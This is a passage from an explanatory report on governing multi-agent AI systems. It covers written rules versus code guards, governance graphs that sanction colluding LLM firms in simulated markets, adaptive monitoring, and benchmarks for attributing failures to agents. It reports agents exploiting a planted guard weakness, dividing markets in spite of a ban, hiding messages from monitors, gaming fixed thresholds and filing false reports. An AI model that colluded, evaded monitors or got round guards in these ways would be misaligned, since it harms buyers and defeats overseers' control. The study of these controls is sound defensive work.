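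No violations occurred under either the detailed written rule or the second guard. The planner never attempted a forbidden action under the written rule, whereas under the second guard it attempted one in 51 episodes, about as often as it broke the rule without a guard. The guard blocked every attempt. The planner could then try something else, and it finished the task properly in 44 of the 51 episodes. The local guard also blocked attempts in 32 episodes, but the planner later committed a violation in eight of them.

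The written rule protects the document only while the model follows it, so a firm that replaces the model has to test whether the new one does. The guard can stop a model that ignores the rule, but it fails if someone corrupts its record of authority or opens a route around it. The guard also blocked 51 attempts that an auditor can examine and that a count of completed violations would leave out. A firm could use both the rule and the guard, though the main test did not include that combination.

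The written rule's perfect score may not carry over to other settings. In simulated markets, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement, whereas a governance graph, a public map of permitted states and sanctions, reduced collusion considerably. One possible reason is that the POLIS planner faced a single recognisable choice and could get approval by giving up one point. Firms in a market can drift into collusion over many rounds, and obeying the ban may reduce their profit in each one.

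Showing agents a limit can also lead them to request the full amount when they need less. In a separate POLIS test, four agents shared computing capacity, and the system capped each request at 30 units. When agents told to maximise the common good needed less than 30 units, they requested exactly 30 in 2 of 256 requests if the cap was hidden and in 16 of 256 if it was visible. The number fell to zero when they were also told to request only what the task needed. The effect is small, but a firm that tells its agents about a 10,000-euro approval threshold might check for clusters of payments just below it.

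The gap between 0 and 22 violations compares whole arrangements and doesn't show that text works better than code, because the planners' instructions also differed. Abdullah X notes that planners given the detailed rule were told that ordinary changes to a document do not lift a restriction, while planners working under the local guard were told which permission it would check. The local guard was also designed to have a weakness, so the experiment measured how often models would use it. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations, and two of the four model families had none. Even with no violations in 384 episodes, the true rate could be almost 1%.

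The main test also involved less interaction than the term "multi-agent" suggests. One planner made every decision, within at most six actions, and the episode ended when it handed the task to a capable specialist, which never ran. No second agent could therefore pass on a false statement, misunderstand a restriction or neglect a check, which are the failures in the payment case. Since every credential in that case could be valid, even a guard that relies on the original authority would have allowed the 40,000-euro payment.

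## Institutions that detect violations and apply sanctions

When the checking agent in the payment case skipped the bank's register, it broke a rule, but the breach had no consequences. An institution is a set of roles, rules, monitoring and consequences, outside the individual agents, that determines what should follow a breach. In January 2026, a group of researchers, most of them at Sapienza University of Rome, published a detailed design of such an institution for language-model agents. *A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) sets out the theory, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested it in a simulated market.

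### The governance graph

A governance graph is a public map of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. The market experiment uses five standings. An agent in good standing is active. Evidence of a violation moves it to a warning, and further evidence leads to a fine. If the violation persists, the agent is suspended and may not produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds. The fifth standing, credited, is part of a sanctioned agent's return to good standing.

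Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return to good standing through clean conduct, and two clean rounds in a row earn it a credit that lowers its fine rate by one step. Without these ways to recover, a sanctioned firm would have more reason to hide its conduct than to change it.

The designers publish the standings, moves, triggers, fine rates and time limits in a file called the manifest. The enforcement program can make only the moves in the manifest, so agents and auditors can read in advance everything the institution can do.

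Pierucci and colleagues also describe smaller graphs. With only two standings, active and suspended, a designer has about three numbers to set, but a minor pricing anomaly brings the same suspension as a blatant cartel. Cautious agents may avoid legitimate conduct, while aggressive ones accept occasional suspensions as part of doing business. A graph with four standings and ways to regain a lost one allows a more proportionate response, but it has at least 18 numbers to set, any of which may be wrong.

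### One case from evidence to log entry

In the experiment, language models run two firms that choose in every round how much of two goods to produce. Buyers suffer if the firms divide the market so that each has one good nearly to itself. A case against such a division goes through five steps:

1. **Evidence.** Quantities, prices and market shares become public after each round. The institution does not read the agents' private notes.
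2. **Detection.** A program called the Oracle looks for four signals: firms that change output in the same direction at once, firms whose quantities stay unusually close, a good that one firm dominates, and a firm that concentrates on one good. It applies fixed thresholds and uses no language model. If the evidence crosses them, it opens a case that names the rule.
3. **Choice of move.** Another program looks up the firm's standing and requests the move that the manifest prescribes.
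4. **Enforcement.** The Controller, which applies the sanctions, confirms that the manifest allows the move from the firm's present standing and that any waiting period is over. It then changes the standing and deducts any fine.
5. **Record.** The Controller logs the move, and both firms see the new standing in their next prompt.

In one run, both firms were under review in round 5, until round 11. A simplified log entry for one of them might read:

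```
case:        probable violation, firm 2
rule:        P2_independent_decision
evidence:    quantities and market shares, rounds 1-4
move:        active -> warning
in force:    until round 11
rules used:  hash of the manifest
```

The hash lets an auditor confirm which version of the rules applied. The log also includes moves that the Controller refused, so an auditor can examine the sanctions the institution withheld as well as those it applied. Over the whole experiment, the Controller refused 244 requests for suspension because the firm had not shown signs of coordination for long enough.

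### How large a sanction must be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which a firm that cares only about profit would choose to comply:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from dividing the market instead of competing, and p is the probability that public evidence triggers a sanction within the monitoring window. S is the expected loss from a sanction, including fines and the profit a firm misses while suspended, with later losses discounted.

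Suppose a violation earns 100 and the institution detects it with probability 0.2. The sanction must be at least 100 / 0.2 = 500 to remove the expected gain. If the institution only took back the 100, a violator would still gain 80 on average.

The condition must be adjusted when a violation lasts several rounds, because Δπ is the gain from one round, while p is the probability of detection over a window that may contain several. Suppose the violation earns 100 in each of five rounds, and the institution checks once, at the end, with a 0.2 probability of detecting it. The total gain is 500, so the sanction must be at least 2,500. More generally, a violation that lasts k rounds requires pS ≥ kΔπ. If the institution instead checks every round with a 0.2 probability of detection, and detection ends the violation, the violation lasts five rounds on average and earns the firm 500. A sanction of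 500 is then again enough, a fifth of what the single check requires.

The experiment copies a market that Lin and colleagues studied in 2024, whose figures give a more realistic gain. The price of each good is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity. Each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. Each firm earns about 1,444 per round if both choose their best quantities given the other's, but can earn 1,800 if each produces only its cheaper good. The gain from dividing the market is about 356, so with a detection probability of 0.2 the sanction would have to be nearly 1,780 to offset it. The experiment's lowest fine takes 35% of a round's profit, or 630, which would not be enough by itself. Repeated violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%. The researchers chose these rates by trying out candidate institutions, not by solving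 the inequality.

The condition includes the violator's gain but not the victim's loss. If the company that runs a checking agent saves 50 cents by skipping a check and has a 1% chance of being caught, a sanction of 50 euros would deter it. That sanction would not replace the 40,000 euros, so compensation has to be a separate amount. Deterrence also requires that somebody made a choice, so a company that does not know its agent skips checks cannot respond to a threat of sanctions until it finds out.

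### The market experiment

Economists call this kind of market Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the total quantity determines prices. Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Agents saw the last 30 rounds and kept notes on their plans, but could not send each other messages.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a market without governance, a market in which every prompt contained a written ban on collusion, and a market with the governance graph. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six configurations. They ran each configuration 15 times in each market, for a total of 90 runs per market.

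They graded collusion in tiers based on two measures, concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a good, which is 0.5 if two firms share the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the goods divided by its average output, which is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both goods and 1 if it makes only one. Some specialisation is normal because each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply, so the tiers depend on the excess over the competitive level, as a fraction of that level. In Lin and colleagues' market, concentration is 0.54 under competition and 1 if the firms divide the market completely. That is an excess of 0.86, which counts as severe.

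| Tier | Excess specialisation or concentration | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | Any, up to the tier 2 limits | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | Above 0.25 or above 0.15 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | Above 0.75 or above 0.50 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | Above 1.50 or above 0.80 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier | | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

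A run can also reach tier 3 or 4 with somewhat lower values if both measures are high. No run in any of the three regimes fell into tier 0, which is for runs with no excess on either measure.

The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. This consistency is more informative than the number of runs (90), because runs with the same models and prompts are not independent. A test that treats each configuration as one observation gives p = 0.031, the lowest value possible with six pairs. The written ban had mixed effects. The mean tier of Grok-4 Fast playing itself fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but that of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

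The institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. Under deterrence in the strict sense, firms would have foreseen the sanctions and complied, so few sanctions would have been needed. The models seem to have responded more to repeated correction than to the threat in the published rules.

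### What the experiment leaves open

The fines may not explain the whole improvement. Under the governance graph, each firm also received a notice every round that listed what the institution monitored, gave both firms' standings and included advice to diversify, whereas the text of the written ban never changed. No regime sent the notices without fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of frequent and specific advice. One sample notice suggests that the difference could matter. The notice, sent in round 25 to a firm run by GPT-5 Mini, listed a penalty rate of 100% of profits and no clean rounds, yet the firm's most recent fine dated from round 11.

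What the institution punishes also overlaps with what the tiers measure. If each firm in Lin and colleagues' market made 30 units of each good, the price of both goods would be 70, as under complete division, and each firm would earn 1,500, more than it would by competing. But the run would fall in tier 0, because the firms would share each good equally and not specialise. No run fell in tier 0, so the agents did not settle on this exact arrangement. However, the study reports no prices, so it is unclear how much buyers gained. Total profits were 16% lower under the governance graph than without governance, partly because of the fines.

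The researchers point out that their market of two firms leaves out contracts, private information and the entry of new competitors. They also expect that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, and they propose tests with more firms, open communication and more languages. All three models were small, fast ones from 2025, and stronger models might be better at both complying and finding loopholes.

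### Why a written rule failed here and held in the POLIS study

The planners in the POLIS study by Abdullah X committed no violations under a detailed written rule, but in the market study, 44% of runs under the written ban ended in severe collusion. A written rule without enforcement can therefore be enough in one setting and inadequate in another. Detail can matter, since the brief POLIS rule worked less well, but the market study tried only one text. Neither study varied the features that differ between them, so any explanation of the different results is conjecture.

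The most plausible explanation is that the market ban was vague. The POLIS rule named a forbidden act and gave the planner alternatives, such as asking for approval. The market ban prohibited firms from specialising in some products and leaving others to competitors. But in Lin and colleagues' market, even a competing firm makes 75% more of its cheaper good than of its other good, so an agent could not tell from the ban how much specialisation was allowed. The same text also instructed the agent to maximise its own profit.

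Complying also meant a larger loss for firms in the market than for POLIS planners. By the figures above, a firm that competes gives up about a fifth of its profit every round, whereas a POLIS planner took a small loss once. The firm's notes carry over between rounds, so the agent can learn that dividing the market is profitable and that nothing happens to firms that ignore the ban. A POLIS planner could also comply by itself, but the structure of a market depends on both firms.

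Researchers could test these explanations separately. They could give market agents a numerical limit on specialisation without fines. If collusion fell, vagueness would probably explain why the ban failed. They could also run the POLIS task over dozens of rounds with a more expensive approval route. If the detailed rule then stopped working, cost and repetition would be the better explanation.

### Market infrastructure and adaptive monitoring

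In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose infrastructure for economies of agents. They expect general intelligence to emerge from many specialised agents that trade and cooperate, so they focus on making the market that connects these agents safe. According to a summary by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the proposal combines well-designed incentives with permanent cryptographic identities, ledgers that nobody can alter, and smart contracts, which are programs that check whether an agent has met the terms of a task. In the payment case, a smart contract could withhold the search company's fee until the account number matched the bank's register. This would give the company a reason to check its source, but smart contracts work only for terms that a program can verify. The governance graph is a much smaller proposal, but it has been tested in an experiment.

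Both designs need somebody to specify the forbidden conduct in advance. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a system that tries to detect harmful patterns that no single agent's program contains, such as a gradual drift towards hoarding. Designers still choose what to measure, for instance how unequally agents share a resource, but the system learns when a change is large enough to matter. It compares each reading with a threshold, which is the normal level plus a small allowance, and adds the difference to a running total. Readings below the threshold reduce the total, but never below zero. Suppose the normal level is 0.20, the allowance is 0.02 and the alarm sounds when the total passes 0.20. One reading of 0.27 adds only 0.05, which disappears if the next few readings are normal. Five such readings in a row bring the total to 0.25 and set off the alarm.

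After an alarm, the system estimates which agents contributed most. It first deducts a penalty from their rewards. If they persist, it installs a patch that blocks the forbidden actions. If it detects signs of collusion, it restricts their communication. In 87,480 simulated runs, the full system reduced violations in 96% of the conditions, by a median of 11.9%. When Alqithami introduced hostile agents, the median delay before an alarm was 71 steps.

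In a resource-sharing game with ten agents, the full system reduced the violation rate from 0.52 to 0.41. Patches alone achieved the same reduction, but penalties alone had no effect, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that local penalties are sufficient. The rate also stayed at 0.52 without the step that identifies the responsible agents. A simple guard that blocked greedy requests prevented every violation and produced slightly more total welfare, so adaptive monitoring is worthwhile mainly where nobody can recognise the harmful act beforehand.

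The agents in these simulations were small reinforcement-learning programs, not language models. A firm could patch its own agents in this way, but it has no such access to another company's agents.

### False alarms and hidden coordination

An institution that sanctions innocent firms weakens its own deterrent. If q is the probability that an innocent firm is sanctioned, deterrence depends on the difference between p and q, and the condition becomes (p − q)S ≥ Δπ. If innocent and guilty firms face the same risk, no sanction is large enough to deter collusion. With a gain of 100, p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the sanction must rise from 500 to 667, and each innocent firm loses an average of 33 per round.

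The market study does not report how often the Oracle was wrong, although the researchers set its thresholds to keep false alarms rare. Under the governance graph, 43 of the 90 runs ended in tier 1, with only mild signs of collusion. The institution took no action in just nine of the 90 runs, so it acted in at least 34 of those that ended in tier 1. Early warnings may have worked in those runs, or many of the warnings may have been unnecessary. In a real market, a rise in energy prices could make every firm cut output in the same round, which is one of the signals the Oracle treats as suspicious.

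A wrongly fined firm has no way to explain itself and can only change its conduct and wait. The governance graph provides for two of the three phases of accountability, information and judgment, but not for debate. Pierucci and colleagues say that the log can help resolve disputes, but the experiment's graph contains no move for a successful objection. A designer could add a standing called "under appeal", in which a person reviews the case before the fine is due.

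Alqithami tries to limit false alarms by raising the alarm threshold when alarms are more frequent than a target rate and lowering it when they are rarer. But the program counts all alarms, including correct ones, so a period of frequent violations can make the detector less sensitive. Alqithami's proof that false causal links between agents stay rare is wrong as written, because it treats the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … as equal to 1, when it grows without limit.

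Hidden coordination lowers p, the probability of detection. If agents cut it from 0.2 to 0.02, the sanction needed to deter a violation that gains 100 rises from 500 to 5,000, but threatening to fine a company more than it owns adds no deterrence. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work in which agents hid messages in ordinary text, and they note that agents can also signal through prices and quantities. The agents in their own experiment had no other channel, so it provides little evidence about secret messages.

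Firms can also coordinate openly while staying just inside the limits. To regain good standing, a firm must bring concentration down to 0.65. A firm with 77% of the sales of its preferred good meets that limit, compared with the 64% it would have under competition in Lin and colleagues' market. On concentration alone, this would count as moderate collusion under the study's tiers. If the other firm did the same with its own preferred good, the run would count as strong collusion because both firms specialised. The institution also monitors specialisation, which makes this strategy harder but doesn't rule it out.

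Human competition authorities deal with secrecy partly by reducing the penalty for a cartel member that reports the others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts leniency and whistleblowing, among other measures, to AI agents. Reports from agents would need independent evidence, because badly behaved agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations used false reports against their competitors.

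### Whether a fine means anything to a model

A fine changes a number in the model's prompt, so it works only if the model's instructions make that number matter and the model reasons correctly about it. Human institutions can also rely on conscience and reputation. Pierucci and colleagues assume that artificial agents may have no dependable equivalent, so their institution relies only on formal sanctions.

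Some models have misunderstood penalties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models that incurred lower penalties in English tended to incur higher ones in Vietnamese. When the researchers cut the payoffs to a tenth of their original size, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties in Vietnamese. That model is now old, but an institution that issues notices in several languages should test them in each one.

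Other experiments let participants pay to punish one another in games where everyone gains if all contribute to a common pot. This option supports cooperation among people, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that it did not increase the models' contributions at any size tested. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that the best conventional models cooperated about as well as people but relied on rewards. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, whereas no model punished more often than it rewarded. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), conventional models in that study contributed 69% to 94% of what they could. Reasoning models contributed 27% to 63%, and their written reasoning included explicit arguments for letting others contribute instead.

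These results suggest that institutions should not rely on agents to police one another at their own expense. They are weaker evidence about the governance graph, where a program imposes the fines and no agent has to pay to punish another. A model that calculates its own advantage may even respond better to a well-chosen fine than one that cooperates by habit, though none of these studies tested that.

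Some sanctions work whether or not the model understands them. A suspended firm, for example, produces nothing. Idowu and colleagues list restrictions on access and exclusion from the network alongside lower scores. Exclusion fails if the owner can re-register the same agent under a new name, so it depends on identifiers that can be traced to a principal.

The principal is also the better target for a fine. If a marketplace fined the search agent for the false account number, the company behind it could delete the agent's memory and carry on. Fining the company gives its managers a reason to repair the agent because they, unlike the agent, have money to lose.

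### Who writes the institution and who checks it

Pierucci and colleagues argue that a governance graph is much easier to check than the agents it governs. An inspector looking for harmful combinations among 100 agents would have to examine 4,950 pairs. The graph stays the same however many agents join, so in their view it needs to be verified only once. After that, the institution only has to track each agent's standing.

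This is true of some of the checks they require, such as whether the graph covers the relevant standings. But they also require proof that sanctions exceed the gains from violations. Those gains and the chance of detection depend on the agents in the market. A new model might find a more profitable scheme or hide an old one better, which would make the same fines too small. An operator should therefore test the institution again whenever the agents change substantially.

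Whoever sets the thresholds and fines can set them in their own interest. A marketplace that sells its own agents could choose limits that its agents meet easily and its competitors' agents do not. The hash of the manifest would show that nobody had altered the rules, but not that the rules were fair. Publishing the manifest at least lets competitors and regulators object to particular numbers without access to anyone's model.

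An auditor needs the market data as well as the institution's log, because the log would show no problems if the Oracle never opened a case. With the data, the auditor can reapply the published thresholds and look for cases the Oracle should have opened. Buyers have the strongest interest in such a check, but the experiment's graph gives them no role and no way to open a case.

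## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

An institution can sanction the right party only after someone has worked out whose conduct caused the harm. When the conduct is an agent's, researchers call this failure attribution. An investigator receives the trace of a failed run, the ordered record of what each agent did, and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Three experts needed 84 hours to do this for 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run, so most of the research is on whether language models can do it.

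### What makes a step decisive

The 184 runs come from 127 multi-agent systems and form Who&When, the first large test of the task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the dataset and calls a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with the action at step t corrected. The mistake at step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts.

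This definition keeps the earlier steps fixed but adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". If that means correcting every later mistake too, a harmless early slip could count as decisive. *ReCast* (2026) avoids this problem by letting the system itself continue from the corrected step.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second benchmark, TraceElephant, which defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. An error does not count as decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, the decisive step is the verifier's.

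In the payment case, the search agent is responsible under Who&When's definition, because a correct account number at that step would have prevented the loss. But the checking agent is responsible under TraceElephant's definition, because the firm could still have avoided the loss until that agent failed to consult the bank's register.

TraceElephant's formal definition would not produce this answer by itself, because it requires every feasible continuation to fail, and the payment agent could still have refused to pay after the missed check. We single out the checking agent only because it had been assigned the check. An investigator therefore has to know each agent's duties before applying the definition.

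The choice of definition also matters in real traces. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) labels the step that introduced an error nobody repaired. In one run, the accommodation agent treats nightly prices as the total for two nights. Later checks correct another part of the budget but not the lodging total. The benchmark therefore attributes the failure to the accommodation agent, whereas under TraceElephant's definition it could be attributed to whichever agent was supposed to check the budget.

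### Repair and blame

Chen and colleagues want their labels to help developers repair systems, and their definition suits that purpose. The firm cannot rewrite another company's search agent, but it can make its own checking agent consult the register, which would also catch false numbers from other sources.

The label is a poor guide to blame. If the firm had not installed a checking agent, the same definition would label the search agent instead, even though that agent would have behaved the same way. Adding a safeguard therefore moves the label from the supplier to the firm, and if labels decided who paid for losses, firms would have a reason not to check. The missed check explains why the error wasn't caught, but the search company still owes an explanation of where the number came from.

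Sometimes the fault lies outside the agents. *TRACE* (2026) describes a planted fault in which an outdated instruction file gives the limit for routine invoices as 50,000 dollars instead of 25,000. An agent then sends a 45,000-dollar invoice down the standard route, bypassing the procurement department. A method that must blame an agent would blame one that followed its instructions, although a field saying that procurement had to review the invoice was also ignored during the run. The fix is to correct the file, and whoever should have updated it bears some responsibility.

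Developers can also classify failures by type. The best-known taxonomy, by Cemri and colleagues, has 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 traces, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). *Dittany* (2026) summarises these as faults in specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and problems with verifying or ending a task. The missed check in the payment case is a verification failure. If nobody had told the checking agent to use the register, the missed check would be a specification failure, and the fix would be a better instruction. The taxonomy also found that poor coordination and design do as much harm as errors by individual models, which gives developers a reason to look beyond the one agent where a failure occurred.

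### Models as judges of a trace

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the agent and step that caused a failure, mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one-pass judging, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In step-by-step judging, it reads the log in order and stops at the first step it labels a mistake. In binary search, it chooses the half of the log that seems to contain the mistake, then repeats this within that half until one step remains.

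Judging the whole log in one pass was best at identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Judging it step by step was best at finding the step that caused the failure, with 14.2% accuracy, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The two accuracy figures are averages over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task provided. A one-pass judge can compare the agents' conduct but tends to miss details in a long log. Step-by-step judging examines each detail, but it requires a decision before the outcome of the run is available.

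The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many runs. On Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, all three correctly identified which agent made decisive mistakes most often. A developer can use that result to decide what to improve first, but an account-taker has to judge a particular run.

### Full traces and re-runs

TraceElephant contains 220 failures from three systems: Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent. Captain-Agent assembles a new team for each task. SWE-agent is a single agent whose planning and tool-use modules are counted as separate components. TraceElephant records what each agent received, including its instructions and the messages it could see, while Who&When's logs contain only what the agents produced. TraceElephant also supplies software for rerunning the systems.

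The main experiments again used GPT-4o, but inside an agent that could look up individual steps. In some experiments, the agent also received the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results.

| Evidence | Agent, with answer | Step, with answer | Agent, without answer | Step, without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Full trace and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 27.6% |

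Someone investigating the payment would usually have the correct answer, since the supplier can state its real account number. When the harm is a bad recommendation or a misleading summary, there may be no agreed correct answer.

Removing the agents' inputs from the full trace reduced accuracy in identifying the agent that caused the failure from 66% to 56%, and in identifying the step from 30% to 19%. Outputs show the order of events but not what information each agent had. Suppose the log shows only that the checking agent replied "verified". The planning agent might have asked it to check the number against the register, or might have told it that someone had already done so. The reply would be the same in both cases, but in the second much of the fault would lie with the planning agent. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When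 failures from the outputs alone.

Even with full traces, early errors were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the judge identified 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Planning mistakes often have no visible effect until much later.

Re-running the agent tests a suspected mistake instead of relying on the judge's reading. In TraceElephant's version, the model proposes up to three candidate steps, each with the output it would expect if the mistake had not occurred. The method replays the run up to a candidate, changes that step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and observes the next three steps. It stops there because Chen and colleagues found that many failures came from the agent system's design and could persist after a correction. The re-run can therefore show whether a correction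 helps over the next few steps, but not whether the task would have succeeded. It improved accuracy in finding the step by three percentage points, or about seven of 220 runs.

DoVer, another system that *Dittany* describes, also tests explanations by intervening and running the task again. This would be difficult in the payment case because the firm would need a simulated bank, the web page with the false number may have changed, and the company that owns the search agent may refuse to replay it.

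### Attributors trained for the task

Developers can also train a model to attribute failures. AgenTracer is a small model trained with reinforcement learning to identify both the agent and the step that caused a failure. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, note that developers of such models inject faults into runs and replay them to produce training examples. Producing many examples this way takes little effort, because the developers already know where each fault is. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that learns without step labels, from runs known only to have failed.

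Planted faults can leave traces that natural ones do not. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) redirected or removed links between steps in real runs, then found that a simple rule could detect the edits perfectly without analysing the failure. A model trained on such data might learn to recognise the edits. The trained systems' scores also have little independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer and three other methods, which had no runnable public code, and could not match the published results.

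### Results with models from 2026

Newer models find the decisive step much more often than GPT-4o did, but they still miss it in about half of the easier runs and most of the longer ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the 126 Who&When runs from automatically generated teams, each of which is at most ten steps long. In repeated one-pass tests, the two models found the exact step in 45% to 50% of these runs.

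Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all 184 runs and gave it the correct answers. LongRCA Bench is a harder test. Its runs are longer, averaging 156 steps, and the judge does not receive the correct answer.

| Runs | Model and method | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, one pass | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When, all 184 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA | 69.6% | 46.2% |
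| LongRCA Bench, sample of 200 | GPT-5.6 Sol, one pass | 53.0% | 17.0% |
| LongRCA Bench, sample of 200 | GPT-5.6 Sol, RCTA | 64.5% | 30.0% |

The same model did much better when the evidence was organised for it. CoLFA starts from the final result and works back through handoffs between agents and through recurring numbers, identifiers or quotations. It shows the model those steps in detail and briefly outlines the rest. In the payment case, the false account number would lead back to the search agent. The missed check would be harder to spot because nobody requested it, so there is no text to match. Three other methods reached 43% to 44% with Sonnet 5.5, so the improvement does not depend on CoLFA's design. RCTA, developed by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, retrieves suspicious steps and compares each with the instructions the agent had received, to determine whether the error was already in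 them.

The scores for naming the agent are less impressive than they look. On the full LongRCA Bench, RCTA with the smaller model DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the responsible role in 51.1% of runs. A baseline that ignores the traces and always names the role most often at fault in each source of runs would have scored 40.3%.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of trace. On the traces in *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the exact step 97.2% of the time, far above any result on Who&When or LongRCA Bench. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure for a tool that would be wrong about most long, natural failures.

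An error rate of half or more may be tolerable when a developer is repairing a system, because they can try the suggested fix and see whether it works. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether their attributions lead to better repairs. People assigning blame often have no such test, so they should treat the output as a lead and check it against the record.

### When experts name different steps

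All these scores measure agreement with labels assigned by people, who did not always agree with each other. In TraceElephant, three annotators first worked independently, then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. Before the discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.64 means that the annotators disagreed 36% as much as expected by chance, not that they chose the same step in 64% of cases.

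Annotators found it harder to agree on long runs. In LongRCA Bench, 22 graduate students labelled the runs, and their work included 310 pairs of labels in which both labels were for the same run. The two labels named the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, the steps were more than 20 apart. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, and the researchers removed 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or inadequate support.

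Some of this disagreement probably comes from misreading, which a second look can correct. The rest is a matter of judgment about which mistake was most serious, and discussion may produce agreement without showing that the rejected answer was wrong. A firm and a search company disputing 40,000 euros have less reason to reach a consensus than three colleagues building a dataset. An account-taker should therefore use an attribution tool that lists the main candidates and the evidence for each, instead of only one name.

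A single label can also depend on the arbitrary order in which agents act. Suppose the firm had two checking agents, and both made the same mistake of not objecting to the false number. If one objection would have stopped the payment, TraceElephant's definition gives the label to the second agent, because the loss was avoidable until that agent also failed to object. If stopping the payment required both agents to object, the label goes to the first agent, because its failure made the loss inevitable. For failures that no single correction would prevent, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most, but two equal contributions would tie. Du and Chen argue that such cases need degrees of responsibility instead of a single culprit.

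## Dividing responsibility among several agents

When two agents contributed equally to a failure, an investigator who may name only one will be wrong, however carefully she reads the trace. The usual check on a suspect is the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. Four invented cases, each with two agents, show where this test fails or where naming only one agent fails.

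Suppose the bank releases a payment as soon as one approving agent approves it, and two agents approve a payment to a false account. If only one had refused, the bank would still have sent the money, so neither approval passes the but-for test. The approvals are redundant causes, and a judge who must name one agent can only choose arbitrarily.

One cause can also pre-empt another. Suppose two payment agents order the same transfer, and the bank carries out the first order and rejects the second as a duplicate. If either agent had not sent its order, the bank would have carried out the other's. The but-for test therefore counts neither agent as a cause of the transfer, even though the first agent's order moved the money.

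An omission can pass the but-for test and still go unnoticed. Suppose one agent makes a transfer to an unverified account, and a second agent, whose job is to halt such transfers, sends nothing. The log records only the first agent, so a reader is likely to blame that agent.

Some harm arises only from the interaction between agents. For example, two stock agents at one firm notice that a part is running out. Each is allowed to order a batch, but neither can see the other's orders. Both order, and the firm pays for a batch it cannot use. If neither had ordered, production would have stopped. Both agents followed their instructions, and neither could have ensured alone that exactly one order was placed.

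### What counts as a cause

Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event, such as this transfer, rather than general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2001) defines it with a causal model, which consists of variables for the relevant facts and equations for how some facts depend on others. Let A₁ be 1 if the first agent approves and 0 if it refuses, let A₂ be the same for the second agent, and let P be 1 if the bank pays and 0 if it doesn't. If one approval is enough, P = max(A₁, A₂). If the bank needs both, P = min(A₁, A₂). The investigator can then change a value and calculate what would have followed.

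Researchers have revised the definition twice. The simplest version, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, introduced, has three conditions. A set of acts caused an outcome if:

1. The acts and the outcome all happened.
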